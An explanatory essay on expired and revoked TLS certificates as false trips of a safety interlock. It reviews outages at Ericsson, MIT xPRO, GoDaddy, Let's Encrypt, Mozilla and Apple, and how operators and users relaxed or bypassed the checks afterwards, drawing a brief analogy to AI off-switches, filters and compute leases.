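# Expired certificates and self-inflicted outages as a warning for AI safety interlocks

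## What is a safety interlock, and why does an expired certificate count as a false trip?

Suppose a web server is running normally, its software is sound, and nobody has stolen its private key. Once its certificate expires at midnight, every client that follows the rules refuses to connect to it.

A client is a program that connects to a server, such as a browser. A certificate is a signed, dated statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a named party. Red Hat's *Certificate Life Cycle*, a software company's manual, compares a certificate to a driver's licence, because an attempt to use it before or after its valid dates fails. But a server is as trustworthy just after its certificate expires as it was just before, in the same way that a driver's ability doesn't change when a licence runs out.

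The date check is a safety interlock, a mechanism that lets a system run only while a stated condition holds. Interlocks protect people around factory machines, chemical plants and lifts, and AI developers have begun to build their own. Any interlock can stop a system that was in no danger. Expired certificates are an unusually clear example because neither the check nor the server it cuts off is defective.

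### A press and its guard

Most of the vocabulary comes from machinery. A power press stamps metal parts, and a hinged guard separates the operator from the moving tool. Opening the guard triggers a switch that cuts the power and prevents a restart until the guard is shut. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for such devices, defines an interlock as a device meant to "prevent the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions", generally for as long as the guard stays open. The idea doesn't depend on moving parts, so the word also fits a check on a network connection.

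Each time the switch stops the press is called a trip. If an operator opens the guard to free a jammed part while the tool is still moving, the trip may save a hand. A false trip is one that happens when there is no danger, such as when vibration has loosened the switch and the press stops with the guard shut and nobody nearby. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of teaching slides on reliability engineering, Lundteigen and Rausand list seven names for this, including "nuisance trip", and suspect there are more. A missed trip happens when someone opens the guard but the switch has jammed, so the press keeps stamping.

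A missed trip can mean a lost finger, but engineers in the process industries take false trips seriously too. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during restart among the effects. Their slides give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, which can itself cause an accident. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points to human error, because people have to investigate and restart the process after every unnecessary stop and can make mistakes each time.

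A bypass is any act, authorised or not, that lets the press run without the interlock. A maintenance engineer with a permit and an operator with a piece of tape can both bypass the switch. ISO uses the word "defeat" for bypasses that a designer could reasonably foresee, and its list of readily available objects that people could use for this includes coins, adhesive tape, string and wire.

The interlock can also break, and its designer has to decide in advance what happens then. A mechanism fails closed if its breakdown blocks operation, and fails open if its breakdown lets operation continue. The European Union's machinery regulation requires interlocked guards to fail closed, so the absence or failure of a component must stop the machine or prevent it from starting.

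The more familiar phrase "fail safe" can be confusing. An electric lock that releases in a power cut is safe for people escaping a fire but doesn't keep burglars out. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term in its glossary entry *fail safe* as preventing damage to specified resources, and warns that the failure might still cause a security compromise. *Dictionary of Information Security* (Slade, 2006) records a usage in which failing safe means failing open, so access continues even for people who should not have it.

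Degraded mode is a state between running and stopping, in which a system continues to operate with reduced capability or access. OSHA's *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, recommends that interlocked guards allow "inching", in which the machine moves forward in small steps. NIST's related term, *fail soft*, refers to shutting down only the affected, non-essential functions after a failure.

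Some interlocks let a machine run only while they keep receiving a signal to continue, unlike the guard switch, which stops the machine when it receives a signal to stop. European Union rules require a remote-controlled vehicle or similar machine to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time. This kind of permission, which lapses after a fixed time unless renewed, is a lease. A certificate works much like a lease with a term of weeks or months.

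### How a certificate works

The server's operator first generates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays secret on the server, while the server gives the public key to anyone who asks. A client can use the public key to verify that the other party holds the private key, but this doesn't prove who that party is. An impostor can also generate a key pair and present it under a bank's name.

A certificate authority closes that gap by checking the applicant's claim to the name, for a website usually by testing control of the domain, and then using its own private key to sign a statement that joins the name to the public key. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, specifies that a certificate contains the names of its issuer and holder, the public key, a serial number, and the dates on which validity begins and ends. The signature covers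 the dates, so nobody can extend a certificate by editing it.

To verify the authority's signature, the client needs the authority's public key. Browsers and operating systems arrive with a limited number of these keys already installed, and engineers call them roots. The organisation behind a root usually signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which in turn signs the server's, so the client has to follow a chain from root to server. For each certificate in the chain, the procedure in Cooper has the client confirm that:

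1. the signature verifies under the key of the authority above;
2. the current time falls within the validity period;
3. the issuer has not revoked the certificate;
4. the issuer's name matches that of the authority above.

One failed check invalidates the chain. The client normally takes the current time from its own clock, so a laptop set to the wrong year will reject valid certificates. Intermediate certificates expire too, and when one does, clients can reject every server whose certificate depends on it, unless they find another path to a root. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or trips several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

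Revocation means cancelling a certificate before it expires, for instance after someone steals the private key. In the older method, the authority regularly publishes a signed list of cancelled serial numbers, which clients fetch. Cooper concedes that news of a theft may not reach clients reliably until the next list, which could be an hour, a day or a week away. Clients can instead query the authority online, which is quicker but makes the check depend on one more machine being up.

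### Why certificates expire at all

A certificate doesn't have to expire in practice, because the standard provides an end date of the last second of the year 9999 for devices that should keep one certificate for life. For public websites, by contrast, the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voting yes. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) lists the stages as 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027, and 47 days from 15 March 2029.

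The sponsors start from the fact that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue, which may later change. A thief may copy the private key unnoticed and can then impersonate the server for as long as the certificate lasts. A domain may change hands while its former owner still holds a valid certificate for it. An earlier proposal from the CA/Browser Forum (2019) cited work on this mismatch, called BygoneSSL, and described certificate lifetimes as the greatest protection then available against it.

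Revocation ought to deal with both cases, but much of the sponsors' argument is that it does not. The rules require authorities to revoke within 24 hours in certain circumstances, but according to the CA/Browser Forum text this does not consistently happen, even when the affected certificates are known. Status servers overload or time out, and clients stop checking. A browser that connects anyway has failed open. DigiCert, itself a certificate authority, adds that browsers often ignore the revocation system altogether.

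The sponsors call the enforcement of validity periods "incredibly reliable". It is reliable because the check needs only the certificate and a clock, so nobody has to discover the theft, report it, publish it or fetch the news of it. Because the check uses no other information, it rejects an expired certificate whether or not anything is actually wrong.

A shorter certificate lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen key. As a rough estimate, the thief has half a lifetime left on average, which is 199 days under the 398-day maximum and about 24 under the 47-day one. This assumes that a key is equally likely to leak on any day of its certificate's life, that revocation never reaches the client, and that each renewal brings a new key. The shorter maximum also raises the number of renewals from roughly one a year to nearly eight, and each is a deadline that someone can miss. The sponsors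 expect the change to encourage automated renewal, though they acknowledge that automation won't solve everything.

### A correct refusal that is still a false trip

Cooper defines a certificate's validity period as the time during which the certificate authority warrants that it will maintain information about the certificate's status. That warranty ends when the end date passes, even if no one has detected an impostor. A client that then refuses the connection is applying its rule correctly. But the rule exists to keep out impostors, and the server in the opening example is genuine, so the refusal is a false trip when judged by the rule's purpose.

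Whether a trip was false depends on the facts of the occasion, which may come out only afterwards. The client cannot tell a forgetful operator from an abandoned server whose key a criminal has picked up, so refusing both is the right policy. Refusing the forgetful operator is still a false trip, just as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is a false alarm even though it responded correctly to what reached its sensor. Some expiries are true trips, as when a certificate lapses in the hands of a domain's former owner. A missed trip occurs when a thief uses a stolen key a month before the certificate expires, because the date check still passes.

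Reliability engineers have a similar category, the spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand define it as an activation without a "specified process demand", where a demand is the event that the safety function is meant to respond to. They also count false demands among the causes of spurious trips. This matters because a literal reading of the definition might exclude expiry, since the passing of the date is exactly what the check specifies. A fire detector, for example, may respond to reflected sunlight or to a welding flame, which is real but isn't the kind of fire the detector is meant to catch. An expired certificate resembles the welding flame because it meets the rule's condition without the danger that the rule is meant to guard against.

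An expiry check differs from a fire detector in that its false trips can be predicted. A fire detector has to infer fire from light or heat, and nobody can predict when it will err. Lundteigen and Rausand model false trips as a Poisson process, in which trips occur independently at a constant average rate. On that model, a detector that averages one false trip every two years has a 39 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. An expiry check has no sensor and relies on a date set when the certificate was issued. If the certificate isn't renewed, a trip on expiry cannot happen before that date and is practically certain at the first connection after it. Every service that relies on the same certificate fails together.

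Engineers can make a fire detector less sensitive so that it has fewer false trips, but it will then miss some fires. An expiry check has no sensitivity to adjust, so the usual fix is for a person or program to renew the certificate on time. The owner could also accept expired certificates for a while, but this weakens the protection.

### From certificates to AI

The same distinction applies to AI safety interlocks. An off-switch is any way for people or automatic systems to halt an AI model, job or service. A filter may block a request or reroute it to a less capable model, which is called fallback when it reroutes. An AI agent may have to ask a person for approval before it acts, and a licensing scheme may stop chips from computing when their lease runs out. A filter can produce false alarms, as any detector can, while a lapsed lease stops a healthy system just as an expired certificate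 does.

Writers on industrial safety doubt that a safeguard will stay in use if it often stops healthy systems. Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the safety function, temporarily or permanently. OSHA cautions that employees may override a guard that interferes with their work, and ISO devotes a chapter to designing interlocks in ways that minimise the motivation to defeat them. Ye and OSHA state these effects without testing them.

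Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* quotes a similar warning from TWCA, a certificate authority that abstained from the 2025 vote on certificate lifetimes. TWCA feared that some websites that failed to automate renewal might switch from HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, to plain HTTP, which has no certificate to expire but also doesn't verify the site's identity. The four browser makers still voted for the shorter lifetimes.

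## How do expired certificates and mishandled keys cause outages?

Organisations already miss renewals often, more than two years before the 47-day maximum takes effect. DigiCert (2026) commissioned a survey of 1,001 IT and security managers in the United States, Britain and Australia in May 2026. *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an expired certificate had caused an outage at 34 per cent of the organisations in the past year, and that nearly one manager in four put the cost of the worst certificate incident above $250,000. Only 17 per cent class such outages as security incidents, while 57 per cent treat them as infrastructure problems.

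DigiCert sells certificate management, so it benefits from alarming figures, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Nearly three-quarters of respondents reported at least five hours of certificate-related downtime, yet only 40 per cent reported downtime from mismanaged certificates. DigiCert doesn't explain the gap, but the three-quarters may be a share of only those who had an outage, or managers may not blame all certificate-related downtime on mismanagement. The survey is reasonable evidence that expiry outages are common, but weak evidence of how long they last or what they cost.

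A forgotten renewal is the simplest cause. Outages also start when automatic renewal breaks, when a manufacturer builds an end date into a product, when an issuer revokes working certificates, and when an issuer stops issuing certificates or withdraws its backing for a key that servers still use.

### Nobody renewed the certificate

On 6 December 2018, millions of smartphone users in Britain, Japan and other countries lost internet access, according to CDRinfo's *Software Issue Casued Networking Outages in Ericsson Systems* (2018). O2, Britain's second-biggest network, and SoftBank in Japan both used Ericsson equipment in their core networks, which connect phones to services such as the internet. Ericsson's initial analysis, reported in its *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), identified an expired certificate in two versions of the equipment's software as the main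 cause.

An expired certificate in Ericsson software left O2 customers without a network for close to 24 hours, Tech Monitor (2018) reported, and the fault hit companies in an estimated 11 countries. Ericsson did not say how many countries were affected, but said most of the affected networks recovered the same day. Its chief executive, Börje Ekholm, apologised and said the company was taking the faulty software out of use. He did not explain why the certificate had expired in software still in use, or who had been responsible for replacing it.

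TelecomTV's *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks* adds that the networks are believed to have failed simultaneously. This is expected, because a certificate inside a software release expires on the same date in every copy. The certificates therefore expired at the same time for companies on different continents whose only connection was their supplier. A spare machine running the same version would not have helped.

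The Microsoft 365 disruption that began on 31 August 2026 may have had a similar cause, but Microsoft's notices during the outage did not confirm it. IsDown's *Investigating user reports of Exchange Online issues* (2026) reproduces notice EX1464935, in which Microsoft gave a start time of 15:08 UTC and a preliminary cause, "an issue within a core authentication configuration" that several services shared. Authentication is how a system checks who is asking for access. IsDown's *Users may experience issues when utilizing multiple Microsoft 365 services* (2026) records that the disruption affected email, Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive, security tools and the Copilot assistant.

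Email delivery and search recovered on 1 September, but other services had problems until 3 September. IsDown puts the total duration at about 77 hours, while the start and end times in *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026), by the vendor Suped, give about 67. According to Suped, Microsoft re-applied the authentication components and restarted connected systems so that the change took effect everywhere.

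The story of a forgotten certificate came from one error message. A post on the blog Born's Tech and Windows World, *EX1464935* (2026), quotes a reader who managed several customers' accounts. When the reader tried to change a setting, Microsoft's software returned an error containing a certificate's identifying code and the words "is expired". The reader inferred that an internal Microsoft certificate had expired, and the post's headline gave this as the cause. Everywan, another vendor, traced the later reports to this message. Before Microsoft had finished its analysis, Everywan pointed out that Microsoft had mentioned only an authentication configuration.

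The message came from Microsoft's own software, so it is good evidence that a Microsoft certificate had expired, but much weaker evidence of what caused the outage. The expired certificate could have been the fault in the configuration or, as Everywan suggests, a symptom of some other fault. The repair doesn't show which, since engineers might re-apply a configuration after replacing a certificate or after correcting some other mistake.

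### Automatic renewal failed and nobody noticed

Automation means that nobody has to remember the date, but a renewal program can fail weeks before anyone finds out. MIT xPRO, a website for professional courses, went down for about an hour on 3 June 2026. Patti (2026), in *MIX XPro Outage #7*, gives the sequence of events:

1. On 5 March, MIT received a 90-day certificate from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues certificates automatically.
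2. On 4 May, 30 days before the certificate's end date, MIT's renewal program asked for a new one. To prove control of the domain, the program had to publish a record in the domain name system, the internet's address book.
3. Let's Encrypt never managed to verify the record. It closed the authorisation after about a week and later deleted the request.
4. On 3 June at 15:29 local time, the old certificate expired. The first alert reached MIT's staff nine minutes later, when visitors were already getting errors.

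At 16:27 an engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read the logs. Claude found the stale request and suggested deleting it so that the renewal program would start over. The engineer deleted and re-created the certificate entry, and the site was back at 16:38. Claude had also wrongly concluded that the code was sound. The team found that a loop in its configuration code was missing a condition, so the code had configured Fastly, the company that relays visitors to the site, to obtain a certificate for MIT's own server as well as for the public address. Patti invited suggestions on how to test for such cases, since the fault arose from the interaction of three cloud services.

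Industry rules require every certificate authority to run test websites with valid, revoked and expired certificates, so that software makers can check that their programs respond correctly. In June 2026, the certificates on the "valid" and "revoked" sites run by Certainly, one such authority, expired, and nobody at the company noticed for 23 days. Certainly's incident report is in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Certainly* (2026), a page on the public issue tracker where authorities post such reports.

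The renewal system depended on outside software but was not set to stay on a version that worked. When the software's maintainers released an incompatible version, the system installed it automatically and could no longer obtain certificates. After an earlier 49-hour outage in 2025, Certainly had set the system to use a stored certificate whenever it could not get a new one. This kept the sites online through short interruptions, but this time it left them running with expired certificates. The monitoring service should have raised an alarm, but someone had set it to ignore certificate errors. That setting was meant for sites with deliberately bad certificates, but it also covered sites whose certificates were supposed to be valid.

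The harm was small because only test pages were affected and Certainly continued to issue certificates normally. The report is unusually frank about how the company's own improvement had made the fault harder to see. Under the old design, the sites would have gone down and triggered an alert. Instead, staff found the problem only through a routine monthly review. They fixed it within seven hours.

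Renewal can also succeed and still leave a site unreachable. APNIC's *The delicate art of cryptographic maintenance* (2026) describes a website that renewed its certificate through certbot, a common renewal program. Let's Encrypt had begun to sign with newer intermediate certificates, and certbot left the relevant one out of the file it prepared for the server. The site's own certificate was valid, but a client without its own copy of the missing intermediate could not follow the chain from the site to a root. Neither a calendar reminder nor a program that checked only the end date would have caught this.

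### The end date was built into the product

Some devices sign their own certificates instead of getting them from an outside authority, and the manufacturer's software sets the expiry date. Cisco's *IOS Self-Signed Certificate Expiration* describes a fault in the software that runs many of the company's routers and switches. Unless a device already ran a corrected version, every certificate it signed for itself was set to expire at midnight UTC at the start of 1 January 2020, regardless of when it was created.

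After that moment, any service that relied on such a certificate for a secure connection stopped working, and a device with the uncorrected software could no longer create a replacement. Owners could either update the software or install a certificate from a certificate authority, since those were unaffected.

The end date was unrelated to the age of the key, so expiry caused an outage while giving hardly any protection against key theft. A device that created its key in December 2019 had a certificate that lasted a few weeks at most, while an older device might have used a single key for years.

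Microsoft faced a milder version of the problem in 2026, when a certificate in its office apps was due to expire in July. According to PupuWeb's *Microsoft 365 apps on Mac and iOS require updates*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers, unsupported versions might switch to a read-only mode, in which people could view and print documents but not edit them. Updating the app would restore all its functions. This degraded mode disrupts work much less than an app that won't open. But the updates required particular versions of the operating system, so someone whose device was too old to run them might have had no way out of the read-only mode.

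### The issuer cancelled certificates that worked

In October 2026 GoDaddy, a domain seller and certificate authority, had to cancel about 400,000 certificates because of an error in its policy document. Each authority publishes such a document, which sets out, among other things, what its certificates contain. An outsider told GoDaddy that some of its certificates did not match the document. GoDaddy's incident report, in Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* (2026), traces the mismatch to policy identifiers and links to the policy text. About 98 per cent of the certificates were the basic type, for which an applicant proves only control of a domain.

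GoDaddy stopped issuing certificates, corrected its policy document and then resumed. It still had to revoke the certificates already in use, because industry rules require an authority to revoke a certificate within five days of learning that it issued the certificate in violation of its own published policy.

GoDaddy missed the deadline, as it had predicted, and reported the delay in a separate Mozilla Bugzilla entry with the same short title, *GoDaddy* (2026). By 23:45 UTC on 18 October it had revoked 170,566 certificates, or 42 per cent of the 404,607 it had first counted. Less than six hours later it had revoked another 56,856. Staff were contacting customers by email, text message and telephone, and were coordinating replacements with government, financial and health services, among others. Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026) gives the final count from GoDaddy's update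 of 22 October as 403,643 certificates. The company had revoked 378,067 of them, and the other 25,576 had already expired.

Some customers were not ready. On 22 October, the Gibraltar Broadcasting Corporation's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that government sites might be unreachable or show security warnings. Officials said there had been no breach, but still advised visitors not to bypass the warnings or enter personal details. The same day, Etail Solutions, an e-commerce software company, told customers that its web application was affected. Its notice, reproduced in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026), describes the revocation as "purely a compliance issue" with no compromise of the certificate.

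The number of revoked certificates greatly overstates the number of outages, because owners who installed a replacement in time had no outage and browsers often ignore revocation. Revocation is meant to protect users from impostors, so for owners who did lose service it was a false trip, since their servers were genuine and no impostor had appeared. Even so, the rule is strict because outsiders can check an authority's conduct only against what it has published. If each authority could decide which of its own errors were harmless, some would excuse serious ones.

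GoDaddy's case was not isolated. HARICA, a Greek authority that supplies universities and research institutions, had written a coming browser requirement into its policy document, then failed to update the document when the browser maker's deadline moved. Its report, in Mozilla Bugzilla's *HARICA* (2026), concerns certificates with a field that the document no longer allowed. *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), from the Czech academic network CESNET, warned administrators that in one day, Saturday 25 July, HARICA would revoke all the server certificates issued through their shared service between 27 March and 20 July. These included certificates that administrators had only just renewed because of an earlier HARICA error.

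### The issuer stopped issuing, or withdrew an intermediate

On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for nearly two and a half hours, from 18:37 to 21:03 UTC, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) attributes the halt to two of its intermediate certificates, which lacked a field marking them for use with servers. The programme that coordinates browser makers' requirements had made that field compulsory for such intermediates from 15 June 2025. The new roots involved dated from September 2025, so the error had gone uncorrected for about eight months.

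Certificates already on websites continued to work during the halt, so it was a problem only for people who needed a new one in those few hours. Most automated systems leave far more time than that for renewal. MIT's renewal program began 30 days before expiry, so it could have outlasted a halt almost 300 times as long. Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce this margin, and waiting to renew by hand on the last day eliminates it.

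Let's Encrypt ended the halt by going back to its older roots, but it then had to withdraw the defective intermediates. These were cross-signed, meaning that an older root had signed a newer root's key so that clients that knew only the older root could still accept certificates from the newer one. Let's Encrypt did not revoke its customers' certificates, which complied with the rules, but it warned that some of them might no longer connect to the older roots unless the server also sent a replacement intermediate. Without that replacement, some clients would have lost their only reason to trust the key that had signed those certificates, even though the key was sound and still in use.

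To limit the damage, Let's Encrypt sent a signal telling renewal programs to replace the affected certificates at once, but some programs couldn't receive it. In a thread on the authority's forum, *Gmail opportunistic TLS distrusting LE-issued certificate*, someone reported that Google's mail servers had stopped trusting their server's certificate. Another member thought the withdrawn intermediates were the most likely cause, and noted that the person's copy of certbot was one version too old to receive the signal. This explanation is a guess about a single server, but it illustrates how a repair can miss the systems that nobody has kept up to date.

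### A known date, a simultaneous failure and a blocked repair

In most of these cases, the information needed to prevent the outage already existed. Ericsson's certificate had contained its end date since it was created. MIT's failed renewal was on record for 30 days, and Certainly's system logged an error each time it restarted and failed to get a certificate. But nobody had the job of checking this information, and no alert brought it to anyone's attention. Mike Nelson, a technology executive at DigiCert, says that organisations need to know every certificate they have, where it is and who owns it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cases support him. Certainly had no alert to warn it before a certificate expired, and listed adding one among its remedies.

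Keeping a spare, the usual protection against breakdowns, also fails when certificates share an expiry date. Two routers with worn power supplies will probably fail in different months, so one can take over from the other, but two routers whose certificates expire at midnight on 1 January will fail together. A mass revocation has the same effect, and every affected customer also needs a replacement from the same issuer in the same few days. GoDaddy had to reach the owners of more than 400,000 certificates and had not finished by the deadline.

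Some repairs took longer because the tools for them depended on whatever had failed. During the Microsoft 365 outage, Microsoft posted on X that customers should look in the admin centre for details, but some could not open it, according to Born's Tech and Windows World. OpenText's *Some users may be unable to connect to Microsoft 365 Exchange Online* (2026), which relays Microsoft's updates, also lists trouble with the administration tools among the symptoms. Cisco devices that had not been fixed could not create the certificates they needed. At MIT, the renewal program had to wait before retrying after its failed attempt, and the engineer shortened the delay by re-creating the certificate entry.

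GoDaddy's customers may also have been briefly unable to get replacement certificates. Pingoru's *SSL Certificates Degraded* (2026) recorded that the company's status page reported trouble issuing new certificates at 00:34 UTC on 14 October, the day it began contacting customers about replacements. This was probably the deliberate halt, because the revocation deadline implies that GoDaddy had confirmed the problem with its existing certificates less than an hour earlier. Stopping was sensible, since otherwise it would have issued more certificates that it had to cancel.

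These dependencies help explain why recovery took an hour in one case and days in another. MIT's engineers could see the fault, had access to the renewal program and could get a new certificate within minutes, so they spent most of the hour finding the cause. O2 had to wait for its supplier. GoDaddy could revoke a certificate by itself, but only the customer could install the new one. Customers who had obtained a replacement but left the old certificate on the server were still cut off.

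## What happened to the security checks that caused outages?

After a security check causes an outage, its operator can repair, relax or remove it, and the users it blocked may already have bypassed it. Users of Firefox and Apple's Macs switched off a check themselves. Browser makers relaxed how they look for revoked certificates, and Google removed a check called key pinning from Chrome. Google Cloud and Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, set out to redesign their checks so that a fault in one would no longer stop everything that depends on it.

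Any of these changes may reduce protection, but it may also be an improvement if the old check caught few attackers or if something else now catches them.

### Firefox users turned off signature checking

An add-on is a small program that gives a browser an extra feature, such as ad blocking. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has required a digital signature on every add-on since 2015, because malicious ones had become a serious problem. *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) reports that nearly all of the 15,000 or more add-ons relied on the same intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecked each user's add-ons about once a day, so they failed for different users at different times over the next 24 hours. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, 40 to 50 per cent of Firefox users had add-ons.

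One of the disabled add-ons was NoScript, which controls whether web pages can run scripts. Tor Browser, a modified Firefox for anonymous browsing, relies on NoScript for its higher security levels, so the false trip removed a safeguard from people who may have badly needed it. The Tor Project's interim advice, in *NoScript Temporarily Disabled in Tor Browser* (gk, 2019), was that anyone who depended on those levels could turn off the signature requirement in the browser's advanced settings, but should turn it back on once a corrected version was out.

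Tor's advice appalled some users. On the project's bug tracker, a commenter called cyberpunks argued that Tor should not encourage people to disable security checks, and proposed turning off JavaScript instead. That would have blocked the scripts NoScript was meant to block and kept the signature check on. But many sites don't work without JavaScript, as someone pointed out under the announcement, and non-technical users might not know which setting to change when. Tor's advice was probably defensible for a day or two, but everyone who followed it had to remember to undo it.

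In its updates during the outage, Mozilla (2019) advised against workarounds, warning that they might conflict with the fixes it was sending out. It did suspend part of the check centrally, though, by stopping Firefox from rechecking signatures, so that people whose add-ons still worked could keep them.

Meanwhile, Mozilla's engineers worked on two repairs at once. One would have made Firefox use a different date when it validated the certificate. The other, which they deployed, was a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the expired one, so the existing signatures became valid again without any change to the add-ons. They released it less than nine hours after the work began, even though an engineer first had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key. Mozilla then removed the temporary suspension.

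Mozilla's response to an earlier outage helped cause this one. It had stopped checking the dates on the certificates it generated for individual add-ons. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that the teams in charge of signing knew the intermediate certificate was about to expire, and that Mozilla had already generated a replacement. The teams saw no urgency because they believed Firefox ignored the dates on all signing certificates, but it still checked them on intermediates. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) also traces this confusion to the earlier change.

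Mozilla kept the signature check and its expiry dates after the 2019 outage. Before a root certificate expired on 14 March 2025, Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned developers that people with old versions of Firefox would lose their add-ons. Mozilla's *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration* gave users a similar warning and added that old versions would also have trouble playing copy-protected media. So for most people, the outage weakened the check for a few days at most, though it is unknown how many Tor users left it switched off.

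### Mac users blocked Apple's server

On 12 November 2020, Macs around the world became sluggish and many applications would not open. Before opening an application, macOS may ask an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. The check was meant to fail open, so if the Mac can't reach the server, it opens the application unchecked. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of posts about the outage, explains that the server was still reachable that day but had become extremely slow, so the Macs kept waiting for it.

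The developer Jeff Johnson found that blocking the connection fixed the problem, because a Mac that can't connect stops waiting. TidBITS's *Apple infrastructure problems causing app launch problems* passed on a one-line command that added the block to a system file, and emphatically warned readers to remove it later. Many administrators blocked the server immediately, according to *Identifying and Managing Apple OCSP*, a support page from Addigy, which sells software for managing Macs. The page now urges administrators to remove the block. CryptoHack's *macOS OCSP disaster* predicted that many people would leave it in place for some time.

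That prediction is plausible, because a forgotten block causes no trouble that its owner would notice. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to run apps in private* (2021) points out that applications usually open faster without the check. The block also can't be limited to particular applications, so the user must choose between normal revocation checks and none. When the check works, Apple can stop signed malware on Macs within minutes of revoking its certificate. A Mac with the block loses this protection indefinitely. The block is a line in a file and has no end date, unlike the planned exceptions that operators of the domain name system make when a site's signatures break.

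Users also had a privacy reason to keep the block. The outage drew attention to Macs sending Apple unencrypted information about which developers' software people were opening, and some users objected. None of these sources gives a count of the remaining blocks, and such a count would overstate the lasting effect of the false trip because it would include blocks kept for privacy.

Apple kept the check but made it less dependent on the server. Johnson observed that Macs had begun to store each of the server's answers for about half a day instead of five minutes. A Mac with a stored answer can still open an application during a short server failure, but it may also keep opening that application for up to 12 hours after Apple revokes the certificate. This loses some protection, though far less than permanently blocking the check does.

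Apple also promised three changes within a year: an encrypted protocol for the check, strong protection against server failure, and a setting that would let users opt out. Nine months later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) found no announcement of any of them, although there seemed to have been no further outages. 9to5Mac later reported that Apple had delivered the encrypted protocol but not the opt-out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) reports that the promises had disappeared from Apple's support page by late September 2023. The current version of the page, *Safely open apps on your Mac*, still describes an online check for revoked certificates.

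### Browsers stopped waiting for an answer

Browser makers had faced Apple's problem years earlier, when they had to decide what a browser should do if a revocation server didn't answer. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, explains why they chose to fail open by connecting anyway, which engineers call soft-fail. A hotel's wi-fi often blocks every other site until the guest has signed in on a secure page, including the revocation server for that page's certificate. A browser that required an answer couldn't show the page. It also couldn't open any site that relied on a particular certificate authority whenever that authority's server was down.

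Langley objected that an attacker who can intercept someone's connection to a website can usually block the revocation check as well. The check therefore works on ordinary days but fails during an attack, like "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It also slowed connections for every user, with a successful check taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it revealed to the certificate authority which sites people were visiting.

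Chrome's developers planned to drop the online check for most certificates and send browsers a list of revoked ones through the update system. An attacker can defeat an online check by blocking it during the attack, but to defeat the list he has to block every update from the moment of revocation. The list had to stay short, so Langley proposed leaving out revocations made for purely administrative reasons, which were the vast majority. In 2014 a serious bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, led many site owners to replace their certificates as a precaution. People again asked whether to turn on the online check. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) replied that doing so would not make them safer.

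If Langley was right, users lost the protection when browsers adopted soft-fail, and dropping the online check later did them little further harm. The list was a better design for the certificates on it. If a stolen key's certificate was not on the list, the expiry date was the main protection left.

Certificate authorities took much longer to give up their status servers. zhullyb's *How's Mozilla CRLite going now* (2025) dates the vote that made the servers optional to August 2023. Let's Encrypt switched its own off on 6 August 2025, in a year when the service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its busiest. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason and simpler infrastructure as the second. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, which don't reveal which sites a person visits. Aas does not give outages as a reason, so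 the closure is weak evidence that false trips drive checks out of use.

The closure did end one strict form of the check. With an option called Must-Staple, a site owner could tell browsers to reject the site's certificate unless the server also supplied a recent statement that the certificate was still good. Browsers that honoured the option failed closed, so an attacker gained nothing by blocking the status server. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from ISRG, the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that "a very small percentage" of subscribers used the option. They lost protection that a list of revoked certificates doesn't fully replace. Others depended on the ordinary status service, and Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025) announced that the shutdown of its own service would be postponed until 1 May 2026 because customers had asked for more time.

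### Google withdrew key pinning

Any certificate authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website, so a single careless or compromised authority puts every site at risk. Key pinning was meant to limit this danger by letting a site tell a visitor's browser to accept only certain public keys from it for a set period. The browser would then reject an impostor's certificate, even if a trusted authority had issued it by mistake.

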